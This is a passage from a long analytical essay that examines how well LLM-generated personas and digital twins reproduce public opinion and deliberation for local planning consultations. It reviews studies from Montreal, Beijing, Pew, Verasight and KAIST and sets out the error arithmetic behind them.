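| Aggregating and summarising | Hundreds of answers | A percentage, a ranking or a list of objections | How to weight the answers and which to report |

A council running a real consultation also frames the question and writes the summary, but respondents can raise other issues, and people the council forgot can turn up. Neither can happen with a simulated panel. If the council publishes its prompts, though, outsiders can rerun the panel with different personas, which nobody can do with a public meeting.

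### Personas and where they come from

The first step, choosing the personas, limits which groups a panel can represent and how accurately. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh, 2026) used ten personas, one Emirati and nine expatriates, to represent the United Arab Emirates during the pandemic. That split was in line with the country's population, but each persona stood for a tenth of the country, so no smaller group could appear at its true size. A larger panel reduces this problem, but somebody still has to think of a group before the panel can include it.

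The organiser then needs facts about the members of each group. Census tables are the cheapest source. They give a realistic mix of ages, incomes and households but nothing about anyone's opinions, so the model fills the gap with what it has learned about such people in general. The resulting personas can be caricatures. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) found that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. Adding a life story makes a persona's answers more specific, but the extra detail is invented if a model wrote the story.

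Other sources record what real people said. Stanford researchers built profiles of more than 1,000 people from in-depth interviews, according to IPS Commons' *AI use needs a cautionary pause*. Toubia (2025) found that detailed personal information helped digital twins capture differences between individuals, although they were no more accurate overall than personas based on demographics alone. *Before It Goes Public*, by Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, describes the agency's Echo tool for testing draft announcements. Echo's personas represent types of Singaporean but draw on transcripts of real focus groups. Using such sources leaves the organiser with less to invent, but it also saves less because somebody has to interview people first.

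### Prompts, models and totals

Koaik and colleagues put three things into each prompt: the persona's attributes, the current situation and the task. The description of the situation matters because it may be the model's only information about the proposal. If the council writes that a bus lane will shorten journeys, a resident can walk down the high street and see that delivery vans cause the delays, but the model has only the council's sentence and its general knowledge of buses.

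A single model normally answers for every persona. If that model underestimates how much older people depend on their cars, it will do so for every older persona, and going from 200 personas to 2,000 won't correct the error. A margin of error calculated from the number of personas wouldn't measure how far the panel's answers are from the public's. The organiser also sets the model's "temperature", which controls how much its answers vary between runs. At zero, the same prompt produces nearly the same answer each time, which can make the panel's results look more certain than they are.

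How a question is framed can rule out answers that people would have given. The PSC, a British consultancy, sells panels of AI "representatives" that score policy options against criteria set in advance. In *Top Use Cases for Synthetic User Research*, it claims that one advantage of these panels is overcoming real audiences' tendency to give neutral responses. But a resident who gives every option three out of five may be telling the council that none of them is much good.

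An organiser who wants a discussion can run the model separately for each persona, so that each contribution responds to earlier ones, or have the model write the whole meeting at once. Readers of the transcript may not be able to tell which method the organiser used.

Turning the answers into a total involves further choices. The simplest method is to average them, perhaps giving more weight to personas from larger groups. Koaik and colleagues go further and calibrate the average against real data. Their personas produce probabilities of going to work, using public transport and so on. For each activity, the researchers calculate:

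prediction = a × (average probability) + b

They choose a and b to fit a year of Google data on people's movements, then test the predictions on later dates. The typical error was 25.75 percentage points with calibration and 78.32 without it, though part of this gap probably arises because the raw probabilities and the Google data are on different scales. The personas contributed less. With one persona instead of ten, the error was 32.15, about the same as the 32.47 of an ordinary statistical model without personas. The test covered only ten dates.

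Calibration was possible because there was a daily record of what people did. A council proposing its first bus lane has no such record, so the percentage in favour would probably be the model's uncalibrated output.

The last step is deciding what to tell readers. In March 2026, the news outlet Axios published findings on public trust in doctors and nurses from a start-up called Aaru, which turned out to have simulated the responses without surveying anyone. IPS Commons warns that even the officials who use such results may not know what data went into the model or how it produced the results.

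### The Montreal transport study

Yu and McKinley (2024), in *Synthetic Participatory Planning of Shared Automated Electric Mobility Systems*, left most of these choices to the model. They wanted a 20-year plan for Montreal covering shared, driverless electric transport such as shuttles, cars and delivery drones. The city had been working on a broader land-use and mobility plan since about 2019 and was collecting public comments on it at the time. Yu and McKinley drew on the city's published reports, including one on citizen focus groups, to design their prompts, but the prompts they published don't contain anything a resident said.

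The whole process takes five prompts:

1. The model is to act as an expert in simulating participatory planning for Montreal.
2. It creates ten stakeholders. The prompt doesn't specify who they should be.
3. It simulates a three-round Delphi exercise, a method in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. This has to produce five issues, five objectives, ten measures of success and a set of weights.
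4. It simulates a 90-minute brainstorming session that produces three rival plans within a budget of 100 million Canadian dollars.
5. It scores the plans, making a "best guess" at any unknown values, and recommends one.

All three plans had to be for shared driverless electric transport, so the stakeholders could not recommend spending the money on ordinary buses.

Yu and McKinley explain that they used Delphi rounds and brainstorming as settings in the prompt and did not simulate the conversations, even between personas. They also mention synthetic focus groups, but none of the published prompts contains instructions for one. They report that longer brainstorming sessions tended to produce more balanced plans. Only the number in the prompt changed, from "60" to "90", so the model was presumably reproducing what people have written about long meetings. The model was GPT-4 Turbo, which is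 several generations old. A newer model would still be writing every participant's part, though probably more convincingly.

In the published example, the ten stakeholders are mostly professionals: a city planner, a transport engineer, a policymaker, an environmental advocate, a technology entrepreneur, an academic, a business owner, and officials from public transport and public safety. One community representative speaks for residents. To see how typical this was, Yu and McKinley ran 150 simulations for each panel size. When they asked for a single stakeholder, the model most often produced an urban planner. Panels covered more kinds of people as they grew to ten members, but most of the members added between ten and 20 fell into existing categories.

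The model gave a weight of 0.30 each to integrating infrastructure and promoting new technology, 0.15 each to traffic flow and the environment, and 0.10 to equity. An environmental plan won with 7.75 points out of 10, ahead of a technology plan with 7.60 and a plan for equity and accessibility with 5.55. Moving 0.05 of weight from equity to traffic flow would have put the technology plan first. The stages of the winning plan add up to 150 million dollars, and whether that fits a budget of 100 million in today's money depends on a discount rate missing from the prompt. The equity plan didn't schedule community outreach and feedback until years 17 to 20.

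Yu and McKinley judged the method by comparing its output with a single simulated expert's and by varying the panel's size and other settings. They found the larger panel's plans more comprehensive and easier to control. No real stakeholder took part or rated the plans, so the study does not support their conclusion that the personas "significantly broaden stakeholder engagement." They suggest comparing simulated processes with a real one. Their claim that the method leaves a clear record is better supported, since anyone can rerun the prompts and see how easily the ranking changes.

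### The Beijing land-use system

*Large language model empowered participatory urban planning* (Zhou, Lin and Li, 2024) describes a system in which simulated residents negotiate with a simulated planner over land in two parts of Beijing. Huilongguan, a dense commuter suburb, and Dahongmen, an older district that was once a centre of the clothing trade, each have more than 70,000 residents. The researchers created 1,000 resident personas for each area, sampling their age, gender, family size and education from population statistics. They added personas for four vulnerable groups: families with children, families with patients, older people living alone and migrants who rent.

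The model first acts as a chief planner and assigns a use to each of 42 plots. It then acts as four junior planners, one for each part of the district. Each junior planner asks the resident personas in its area what they need, lets them argue, and revises the plots there. Later revisions can respond to earlier ones. In Huilongguan, for example, the planners for two areas converted commercial plots to other uses, and the planner for a third then turned an open space into business premises because there were none left nearby. A fixed check looks for breaches of the planning rules, such as too few hospitals, and the chief planner corrects them.

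The researchers had already made many of the decisions by this point. They kept existing housing and the main green spaces, treated all other plots as vacant, and allowed eight uses for them, from schools to parks. The personas could therefore ask for a clinic but not for more homes, which a migrant who rents might have requested first. The researchers also left out landowners, developers and officials, along with land ownership and building costs. Homes in Dahongmen stand among shops and warehouses, but no persona was assigned to point out that a plot treated as vacant had a business on it.

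Zhou and colleagues gave each finished plan four scores between 0 and 1. Service is the average share of facility types within 500 metres of a persona's home, and Ecology is the share of personas living within 300 metres of a park or open space. The other two depend on what the personas want. For each persona, the model lists the three to five types of facility that such a person needs most, and the persona's score is:

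score = (listed types within 500 metres of home) ÷ (all listed types)

If the list for an older widow contains a clinic, a hospital, a park and a recreation centre, and the plan puts all but the hospital nearby, her score is 0.75. Satisfaction is the average score across all the personas, and Inclusion is the average across the vulnerable groups.

| Plan | Satisfaction, Huilongguan | Inclusion, Huilongguan | Satisfaction, Dahongmen | Inclusion, Dahongmen |
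|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random allocation | 0.708 | 0.698 | 0.691 | 0.701 |
| Human planners | 0.692 | 0.714 | 0.750 | 0.755 |
| Simulated chief planner alone | 0.735 | 0.719 | 0.756 | 0.777 |
| After discussion with personas | 0.784 | 0.764 | 0.784 | 0.794 |

The human planners were eight professionals from Britain and China. The discussion with personas produced the best Satisfaction and Inclusion scores in both districts, but a slightly lower Ecology score. In Huilongguan, however, a random allocation that met the minimum number of each facility had a higher Satisfaction score than the professionals' plan, so a plan may score fairly well on Satisfaction just by scattering facilities around. Nobody asked residents of either district what they needed or what they thought of the result.

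Zhou and colleagues use Arnstein's terms to argue that the system goes beyond tokenism because citizen members control the content. These members are personas, and the researchers say elsewhere that they don't aim to replace real people.

### When personas rate the plan they shaped

The improvement in Satisfaction was largely a result of the test's design, because the same personas' needs shaped the discussion that changed the plan and then determined the plan's score. The higher score shows that the system can turn stated needs into a map, which was not guaranteed, but it can't show that real residents have those needs.

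Suppose that older people in Dahongmen mostly want a park where they can meet their friends, but the model generates a request for clinics on their behalf. The plan gains clinics and the Satisfaction score rises, but the residents don't get their park. The test can't detect the mistake because it affects the plan and the test in the same way. The comparison with the human planners is also unfair, because they worked from their own understanding of what residents need, and nothing in the study indicates that they saw the personas' lists. If the lists were wrong, the lower-scoring plan might have been better.

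The Montreal study is more circular still, because a single model wrote the objectives, the weights, the plans and the scores.

It is normal for people to rate a plan they helped to shape. Planners have good reason to count their approval as a success, because these people will live with the result and satisfying them is part of the plan's purpose. Satisfying a persona has no value in itself, so its rating is useful only if it predicts what real people would think.

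Zhou and colleagues could remove this circularity without much difficulty by asking a few hundred residents which facilities they need most and rescoring the same plans against those lists. Koaik and colleagues avoided the problem by testing their predictions against people's recorded movements. The PSC also describes the right kind of comparison, a pilot in which synthetic scores "closely matched real workshop results", but it doesn't name the client or give any figures.

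### What governments are known to use

There is little evidence of governments using simulated panels, and much of it comes from companies that sell them. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) reports that public institutions are increasingly turning to AI to anticipate how communities will react to policies, but names no institution that has done so. Tools that sort real people's comments are much better documented. MHCLG Digital's *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026) names the English planning authorities testing one such tool and says the trial received £45,000.

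Electric Twin, a British firm that sells "synthetic audiences", is unusually well connected in government. Its founders, Ben Warner and Alex Cooper, both worked on the government's pandemic response, and Simon Case, a former cabinet secretary, has joined its board. In Government Transformation's *Permission to go*, Warner suggests that the energy department could use synthetic audiences to explore policies and look for side effects. But he also says that selling to Whitehall is hard, which he blames on procurement rules, and he mentions no government contract. The firm's named customers include News UK and the mobile operator Lebara, according to CMOtech UK.

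The 96 per cent accuracy figure comes from the firm itself. Greenbook's *Electric Twin*, a company profile, gives it as "up to 96% (1-MAE)", where MAE is mean absolute error, presumably the average gap between the predicted and actual percentages. At best, then, the predictions are off by four percentage points on average, which doesn't mean they are correct for 96 people in 100. This measure can also make a poor prediction look good. If the real answers to a question split 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent across five options, someone who knew nothing and guessed 20 per cent for each would be off by six points on average and score 94 per cent.

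The London School of Economics led a study that compared Electric Twin's simulated answers with those of 7,755 people recruited through seven services. On most questions the simulated answers fell within the range of the human results, according to Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study*. But the seven services' results differed by 10 to 20 points on voting, so falling within that range could be easy. Electric Twin funded the study and Warner co-led it.

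*Towards an LLM-powered Social Digital Twinning Platform* (Gürcan, Falck and colleagues, 2025) describes a research demonstration that simulates pupils dropping out of school in Kragerø, a Norwegian municipality, and could easily be mistaken for a local government project. The researchers combined the locations of real homes and schools with an artificial population based on European data about living conditions. They made every rural pupil drop out "for demonstration purposes". A user can select a pupil on a map and ask why they dropped out, and the language model will give a reason that fits the pupil's profile, such as a long journey to school. An official who didn't know about the set-up could take that reason for a finding. The language model supplies only the conversation and has no effect on what the simulated pupils do. The researchers say they have not formally evaluated the system.

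Samukawa, a Japanese town planning to combine some of its public facilities, is the clearest case of a named authority using personas. *博報堂、生成AIで自治体の政策検討を支援* (2026), a press release from Hakuhodo, the advertising company running the project, describes a "Virtual Citizens' Meeting" with personas built from open data and anonymised town records. Town staff and residents work with the personas in workshops, so the panel supplements public involvement rather than replacing it.

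Singapore's Echo has a similarly limited role. Its team used it to test a sample Budget announcement about subsidising pay rises for lower-paid workers. A small-business owner persona objected to the cost and regulatory burden, while a "critical intellectual" asked what would change once the three years of subsidy ended. GovTech Singapore calls such responses "hypotheses, not conclusions" and wants officers to take them into focus groups with real people.

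Matsumoto (松本), in *A班報告 地方自治体 2025L組織*, a report from Doshisha University, describes more routine use, based on an interview with an unnamed Japanese local authority. The authority tried generative AI in 2023 and introduced it across all departments in 2024, under an ordinance that governs its use. Staff use personas to get a quick idea of how a certain type of person might feel in a given situation. They don't base policy on the answers, partly because of doubts about the model's training data. The authority still surveys its citizens and consults an online panel of real residents, and staff make the final judgement. Matsumoto is not sure that this safeguard will hold, because some employees use AI often and others have never tried it, so they may not all know when to distrust its answers.

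## How closely personas match public opinion

Of the ways officials use personas, getting a quick idea of what residents think is the easiest for researchers to test. Most of these tests use national political questions in the United States, where many good surveys are available for comparison. Local planning questions are different, so personas that do well in these tests may still misjudge what residents think of a proposed bus lane.

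### The first silicon samples

Argyle, Busby, Fulda and colleagues (2022) introduced silicon sampling in *Out of One, Many*. They wrote short first-person "backstories" for real respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, using facts the respondents had given about themselves. GPT-3, an early language model, used each backstory to predict how that person had voted for president. According to the research notes *AI-generated survey data*, its predictions across three elections had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.94 with the respondents' own answers, where 1 is a perfect match.

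This was a striking result for a model not trained to predict votes, but the task was made easier by backstories that included the person's party and ideology, which together predict how most Americans vote. Argyle and colleagues made a fairly modest recommendation, that researchers studying American politics could confidently use a silicon sample to explore hypotheses before paying to test them on people.

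In a later paper, *Synthetic replacements for human survey data*, Bisbee (2024) had ChatGPT adopt personas and rate 11 social and political groups on a "feeling thermometer", a scale from cold to warm. The average ratings were close to those in the real survey, but they varied less from one persona to the next, a weakness that a comparison of averages would miss. For a consultation, that variation can matter more than the average. A town where half the residents love a scheme and half detest it has the same lukewarm average as a town where nobody minds either way, but the scheme will cause conflict only in the divided town.

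### The Pew and Verasight tests

Two organisations whose work is interviewing people published large tests of simulation in 2026. Both have some reason to hope it fails, but their results broadly agree with those of academic researchers who have less at stake.

Pew Research Center researchers gave language models profiles of survey respondents and compared the answers of the resulting "digital twins" with the results of high-quality polls. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, concludes that the twins estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. The twins also exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look almost universal when real opinion was more divided. A council that saw near-unanimity among its personas might think it could safely skip the question at its public meeting.

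The Pew Research Center's findings fit its account of earlier research. In a Q&A on polling, Pew says that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones, and understate disagreement. It accepts that AI may get better at imitating people's answers.

Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people, gives more detail in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026). The paper describes three discouraging tests, then a fourth using THESEUS, the strongest simulated poll the researchers could build. THESEUS starts with 1,000 anonymous records from a large census survey, so each persona has a real person's combination of age, education, income and location. Statistical models trained on about 15,000 Verasight interviews then give each persona a party, an ideology, a 2024 vote, a view of its finances and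 a main source of news. GPT-5.4 reads the profile and estimates how likely such a person is to choose each answer. Finally, the researchers weight the personas to match the population and add up the probabilities.

On 16 political questions, THESEUS's percentages differed from those in Verasight's real surveys by an average of 6.6 points. It came within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress and within 2.1 on whether they approved of President Trump. Pollsters have published thousands of results on Trump's approval for language models to learn from. The largest error, 12.8 points, was on how much people had heard about the American strike on Venezuela in January 2026, which happened after the model was trained. THESEUS was off by 11.0 points on how to balance taxes and spending in the federal budget, and by 8.8 on whether Washington, DC should become a state.

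The third test covered topics further from party politics. The researchers simulated 2,000 respondents answering 52 questions on subjects including health care, education and technology, and the average error was 14.5 percentage points. The questions had 305 possible answers in total, so the average answer drew about 17 per cent of respondents, which is not much larger than the average error.

Morris and colleagues tried several ways to improve THESEUS. Telling the model to reason step by step about each persona cut the average error from about 8.0 points to 6.7. Using a smaller version of the same model made little difference, and neither did combining GPT with Claude, which suggests that models from different companies share many of the same mistakes. Adding current news to the prompts made most answers worse. The model used the news summary as a guide to what the personas should say, and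 their answers converged on it.

Even THESEUS depends heavily on human surveys and the researchers' judgement. Morris and colleagues estimate that collecting the 15,000 interviews would cost $65,000 to $70,000. They also told the model how often to expect "don't know", ranging from 2–5 per cent for presidential approval to 18–35 per cent for obscure policies. This is sensible, since their first simulated respondents almost never gave that answer, but it means the results partly reflect the researchers' own estimate of how many people have no opinion.

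### What an error of 6.7 points means

With 5,000 personas, THESEUS had a mean absolute error (the average gap between simulated and real percentages) of 6.7 points. One way to judge that error is to work out how small a random sample of real people would be equally inaccurate.

Suppose that a proportion *p* of the public would choose some answer. If a pollster asks *n* people at random, the standard error of the result is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is largest when *p* is one half. It then equals √(0.25/*n*). When errors follow the usual bell curve, the mean absolute error is 0.798 times the standard error, *s*. Working backwards from 6.7 points gives:

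s = 0.067 ÷ 0.798 = 0.084

n = 0.25 ÷ 0.084² ≈ 35

So 5,000 personas were about as accurate as 35 people chosen at random. Even 35 is generous, because the questions had between three and six possible answers and most answers attract fewer than half of respondents. If five answers drew 20 per cent each, *p*(1 − *p*) would be 0.16 and 23 people would be enough. The same calculation for individual questions shows how much the subject matters:

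| Question | Mean absolute error | Equivalent random sample, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for Congress | 1.8 points | 490 people |
| Approval of President Trump | 2.1 points | 360 people |
| All 16 questions, with 5,000 personas | 6.7 points | 35 people |
| Federal budget | 11.0 points | 13 people |
| Awareness of the Venezuela strike | 12.8 points | 10 people |

Real surveys fall short of a perfect random sample too, because some kinds of people are harder to reach or less willing to answer. The Pew Research Center (2023) checked online surveys against reliable benchmarks and found average errors of 2.6 points for panels recruited at random and 5.8 points for "opt-in" surveys, which anyone can volunteer for. By the formula above, an opt-in survey with that error is about as accurate as a random sample of 47 people, however many volunteers filled it in. THESEUS's overall error doesn't look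 much worse than that of a cheap opt-in survey, though the comparison is rough because the questions and benchmarks were different.

The gap is wider for subgroups of the population. In Pew's comparison, the randomly recruited panels had average errors of 1.7 to 3.8 points for every subgroup, including those hardest to reach. THESEUS's errors were 10.4 points for independents, 11.7 for Republicans and 13.8 for Democrats. Its national figures were more accurate because errors for different groups partly cancelled out.

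More personas don't help much because they reduce only one of the two sources of error. In simplified form:

average squared error = bias² + (variance of one answer ÷ n)

The second term is noise, the chance variation in who is on the panel and how each persona answers. It shrinks as *n* grows. The first term is the error that remains however many personas the panel has, because the model or the profiles are consistently wrong in the same direction.

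Suppose the bias is 6.5 points and each persona answers yes or no. With 500 personas, the noise has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the combined error is about 6.9. Using 5,000 personas cuts the noise to 0.7 points, but the combined error is still 6.5. Similarly, when Morris and colleagues raised the number of personas from 500 to 5,000, the mean absolute error fell only from 6.8 points to 6.7. The usual margin of error for a sample of 5,000, about 1.4 points, accounts for the noise but not the bias.

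### The 2026 Senate races

A language model's training data may include the results of old polls and elections, so the model could do well on a test of past opinion by recalling them. Verasight avoided this problem in *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* by predicting elections that had not happened yet. Its researchers created 1,000 personas for each of 14 competitive states, asked OpenAI's GPT-6-sol how each persona was likely to vote, and froze the forecasts five weeks before election day.

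| | Simulated polls | Polling averages from the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the margin between the parties (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

These errors can't be compared directly with the 6.7 points above, because a root-mean-square error gives extra weight to large errors and a margin moves by two points when 1% of voters switch sides. An error of 8.3 points in the margin equals an error of about 4 points in each candidate's share of the vote.

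Simulation did worse than the polls, but perhaps by less than Verasight's title implies. The polls leaned the same way as the simulation, and *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) found that pre-election polls generally understated the Democrats' advantage. Removing the average lean from each set of forecasts would leave errors of about 6.0 points for the simulation and 5.1 for the polls. A difference of one correct winner means very little with only 14 races.

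Elections are also a favourable case, as Verasight says, because there are two main candidates, most voters have a stable party, and the researchers could calibrate their personas to the 2024 result. Even so, the personas understated the differences between demographic groups, though they usually got the direction right. Their largest errors were for young voters, independents who leaned towards neither party and people who had not voted in 2024. Planning consultations often miss people who seldom vote, so a panel that represented them badly would be weak where a council most needed help.

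### Flattening

Flattening, in which personas from the same group answer too much alike, affects even a panel with the right average. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, trace it to how developers train models. Because a model learns to produce likely text, it tends to repeat the answer it predicts is most likely for a group, whereas real members would also give many other answers.

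The second problem they describe is that most text online doesn't state who wrote it, so much of what a model associates with, for example, blind people comes from what sighted people have written about them. A persona can therefore sound more like an outsider's impression of a group than like a member of it. Wang and colleagues found evidence of both problems in four models, using studies with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. Those models are old now, but the newer tests point to similar problems.

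Suppose 60 per cent of older drivers in the town oppose the bus lane, as do 40 per cent of students. If the model gives every persona the most likely answer for its group, all the older drivers will oppose the scheme and none of the students will. This increases the difference between the groups from 20 points to 100, and the results no longer include any older drivers who want the bus lane. But if the panel has equal numbers of each group, overall opposition in the panel will still be 50 per cent, which is correct.

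This could explain how Pew's twins exaggerated the differences between groups. Verasight's personas understated them, putting both Democrats and Republicans too close to an even split. THESEUS has the model give a probability for each answer, which avoids turning a 60 per cent majority into unanimity, but the model may have spread the probabilities too evenly. How an organiser asks the question might therefore affect which distortion results.

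Accuracy also seems to depend on the topic. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, covering seven topics such as health, crime and employment. The models understated the differences between groups on some topics and exaggerated them on others, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. Different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. These errors are hard to correct because an organiser can't just scale all the differences by a fixed amount.

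Ratto also compared the models with a simple rule that assumes every group gives the survey's average answer. The rule was more accurate. On this evidence, a council that knew its town's average opinion would estimate renters' views more accurately by assuming they matched that average than by asking a model to answer as renters. The models were least accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. These groups are largely Arnstein's "have-nots". On some questions, the models also erased real differences between groups in access to services, which planners consulting on clinics or bus routes would need to know about.

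Personas may also combine opinions in unrealistic ways. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with people's answers to 52 questions in the 2024 US General Social Survey, and found that the models distorted how people's opinions relate to each other. This matters to a council looking for a compromise, since it needs to know how many people oppose the bus lane but would accept it with more disabled parking. The council could not work out that number from separate percentages for each question, even if both were accurate.

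A good test should therefore look at the whole spread of answers within a group. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public involvement in AI, is developing one under the researcher Evan Hadfield. According to eWEEK, its Digital Twin Evaluation Framework starts with real people's answers from Global Dialogues, the project's surveys and discussions about AI. The evaluators give a model a description of a group's make-up and examples of how the group answered earlier questions. The model then predicts what share of the group will choose each answer to a new question, and the evaluators compare its predictions with the real shares. A model that always predicted the majority view would score badly because it would leave out the dissenters.

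An organiser could use the framework to identify which groups a model represents badly, but it doesn't set a standard for how accurate the model needs to be. It also relies on giving the model people's earlier answers, which a council may not have for its own residents.

### Twins based on interviews

Supporters of simulation can reply that most of these personas contain very little about any real person. The best-known attempt to fix this is the Stanford study by Park and colleagues, which used in-depth interviews. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) reports that its digital twins reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

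Comparing twins with people's own consistency is reasonable, since a twin shouldn't be expected to predict someone's answers better than that person can repeat them. But readers can easily mistake the 85 per cent for the share of answers that the twins got right. *Twin-2K-500* is a dataset for building twins of over 2,000 people from their answers to more than 500 questions. According to *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins based on it matched 72 per cent of people's answers, which was 88 per cent of the rate at which people matched their own. The people must therefore have repeated about 82 per cent of their answers.

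Even 72 per cent accuracy can be unimpressive. If 70 per cent of people agree with a statement, a program that answers "agree" for everyone will be right 70 per cent of the time. A twin should also predict who disagrees. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* tested this in 19 studies with 164 outcomes and found an average correlation of only about 0.2 between the twins' answers and those of their human counterparts. The twins therefore contain some information about individuals, but far too little for a council to treat a twin's answer as that resident's view.

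Other follow-up studies have also been disappointing. Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, surveyed 996 Americans and had an AI interview them. Its researchers then simulated the same people using increasing amounts of information about them, from none to demographic details and full interview transcripts. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports that they concluded simulation is suitable for exploring the likely direction of opinion but should not replace measurement. Prolific would lose business if simulation replaced measurement, but *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) also reports a new study in which digital twins failed to replicate the views of the people they were modeled on.

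A council that interviewed hundreds of residents to build twins could have asked them about the bus lane in the same interviews. The twins would save money only if the council reused them for many later decisions, and by then some of the residents would have changed their minds or moved away.

### Product ratings

The strongest result in favour of simulation comes from market research. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier et al., 2025) compared simulated shoppers' answers with 9,300 human responses from 57 surveys about personal care products. The consultancy PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive collaborated on the study.

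When the researchers asked a model directly how likely a persona was to buy a product on a scale from one to five, the answers bunched together unrealistically. They got better results by letting the persona reply in its own words. A second program measured how close the reply was in meaning to a set of reference statements, one for each point on the scale, and converted these measurements into a spread of ratings. This method reached about 90 per cent of the reliability of the human surveys and produced a spread of ratings similar to theirs.

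Verasight didn't try this technique, so simulation may be able to produce smaller errors than Verasight found. A council could easily use it by having each persona write a sentence or two about the bus lane, then converting the replies into numbers. The 90 per cent figure measures how well the simulation distinguished popular products from unpopular ones, relative to how consistently human samples did so. That ability could help an organiser choose which of several designs to develop, but the figure doesn't mean that the simulated level of support for each product was within ten points of the truth.

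Toothpaste is also an unusually easy subject for a language model, because the internet is full of reviews of similar products and shoppers in different towns want much the same from toothpaste. A few simulations of broader opinion have also done well. In the study funded by Electric Twin, most simulated answers fell within the range of seven human surveys. CMOtech Asia reports that the researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards, and disclosed that they hold shares in the company.

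### Why local planning is a hard case

Local planning questions have most of the features that made the personas inaccurate in these tests. They are usually new, so nobody has polled residents about them. For a proposed bus lane, for example, the model has to infer residents' views from what people have said about bus lanes elsewhere.

Party loyalty is also less useful for predicting views on local schemes. Verasight found that party, ideology and past vote account for over 95 per cent of the variation in presidential approval, and THESEUS was most accurate where these determined the answer. Views on a bus lane probably depend more on where someone parks, whether their street will get the diverted traffic and how far they can walk. Even THESEUS, which uses census records, locates each persona only within an area of at least 100,000 people, so it can't distinguish a resident of the high street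 from someone five miles away.

The question closest to planning in Verasight's tests produced one of the worst results. In its first study, which Morris (2025) describes in *Your Polls on ChatGPT*, the company gave GPT-4o-mini the traits of real survey respondents and had it predict their answers. The question was whether they would rather limit local zoning rules so that developers could build more homes or leave the rules unchanged. The model got the more popular answer wrong, overestimated support for both sides and produced almost no "don't knows". A current model might well do better, but this question was about zoning in general, and predicting opinion on a particular building on a particular road would be harder.

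Giving the personas more information about the scheme may not solve the problem. In Verasight's test with news summaries, the personas moved towards whatever the summary implied. A council is likely to describe its own bus lane favourably, so the panel could repeat the council's opinion back to it as if it were the public's.

Even an inaccurate simulated panel might estimate local opinion better than an unrepresentative public meeting does, but it compares badly with a survey. A random sample of 100 residents would be off by about four percentage points on average, a smaller error than THESEUS had on national politics using 15,000 interviews.

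That sample is hard to get. Morris and colleagues say that only 0.5 to 2 per cent of Americans complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts. At that rate, a council would have to contact between 5,000 and 20,000 people to get 100 responses, and some towns don't have that many adults. Letters and visits may do better, but they take time and money, and the people who respond may still differ from those who don't. For a small decision early in planning, a council could reasonably decide that it only has the time and money for a rough simulation.

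The council would then have to treat the result as very rough. If 54 per cent of residents support the bus lane, a panel with an error of seven points could put support at 47 per cent, turning a majority into a minority. The council also can't tell from the panel's output whether the personas are off by two points or by 13 on its question, so it would have to ask some residents to find out.

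## Whether simulated deliberation resembles real deliberation

A survey records what residents think of the bus lane now, and many of them will hardly have thought about it. Deliberation gives them evidence, time and the chance to question each other. An older driver might drop an objection after reading that the scheme keeps the disabled parking, and a student might form one after talking to a widower who can't walk far.

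Participants in America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of 526 American voters, became slightly less hostile to the opposing party. Their policy opinions also grew closer together, according to *DeliberationBench* (2026). In an experiment of 4,088 conversations, other people discussed the same kind of question with a language model, and their opinions moved slightly further apart.

A simulated deliberation has no real participants, so its result is evidence about a real public only if the personas start with roughly the public's opinions and any changes in those opinions come from what the personas hear from each other. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested both conditions. The researchers, most of them at the South Korean university KAIST, compared six language models with national surveys and then with a real deliberative poll.

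### Korean personas before any discussion

Jang and colleagues took eight questions about the environment and the low birth rate from two national surveys and reduced each question to a choice between two policies. They put the questions to 640 Korean personas, who had life stories and were spread evenly across sex, age, education and region. The main model was GPT-6-sol, which Verasight also used for its Senate forecasts.

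Across demographic groups, the share of personas choosing a policy differed from the share of real people choosing it by an average of 29 percentage points. For example, almost every persona preferred flexible working for parents to higher parental-leave pay, but only 61 per cent of the public did. The personas also did not reliably show which groups favoured a policy more. In 110 comparisons between groups, they matched the direction of the real difference 49 times, reversed it 51 times and tied 10 times, which is about what would be expected by chance.

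They also understated differences within groups. The researchers gave some personas the original questionnaires, which offer up to nine options and ask for a first and second choice. Two personas of the same sex, age band, education and region picked an identical pair of options 46 to 47 per cent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 per cent for two real people matched in the same way.

Richer persona descriptions didn't solve the problem. Without any persona, the model's answers were 41 points from the public's on average across the eight questions. Adding four demographic facts cut that to 30, and adding a whole life story gave 31. The other five models were 23 to 31 points away. These errors are much larger than THESEUS's on American politics, though the measures differ. Party loyalty is probably a poor guide to how people rank two reasonable policies, as it is with local planning questions.

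### Changing sides without hearing anyone

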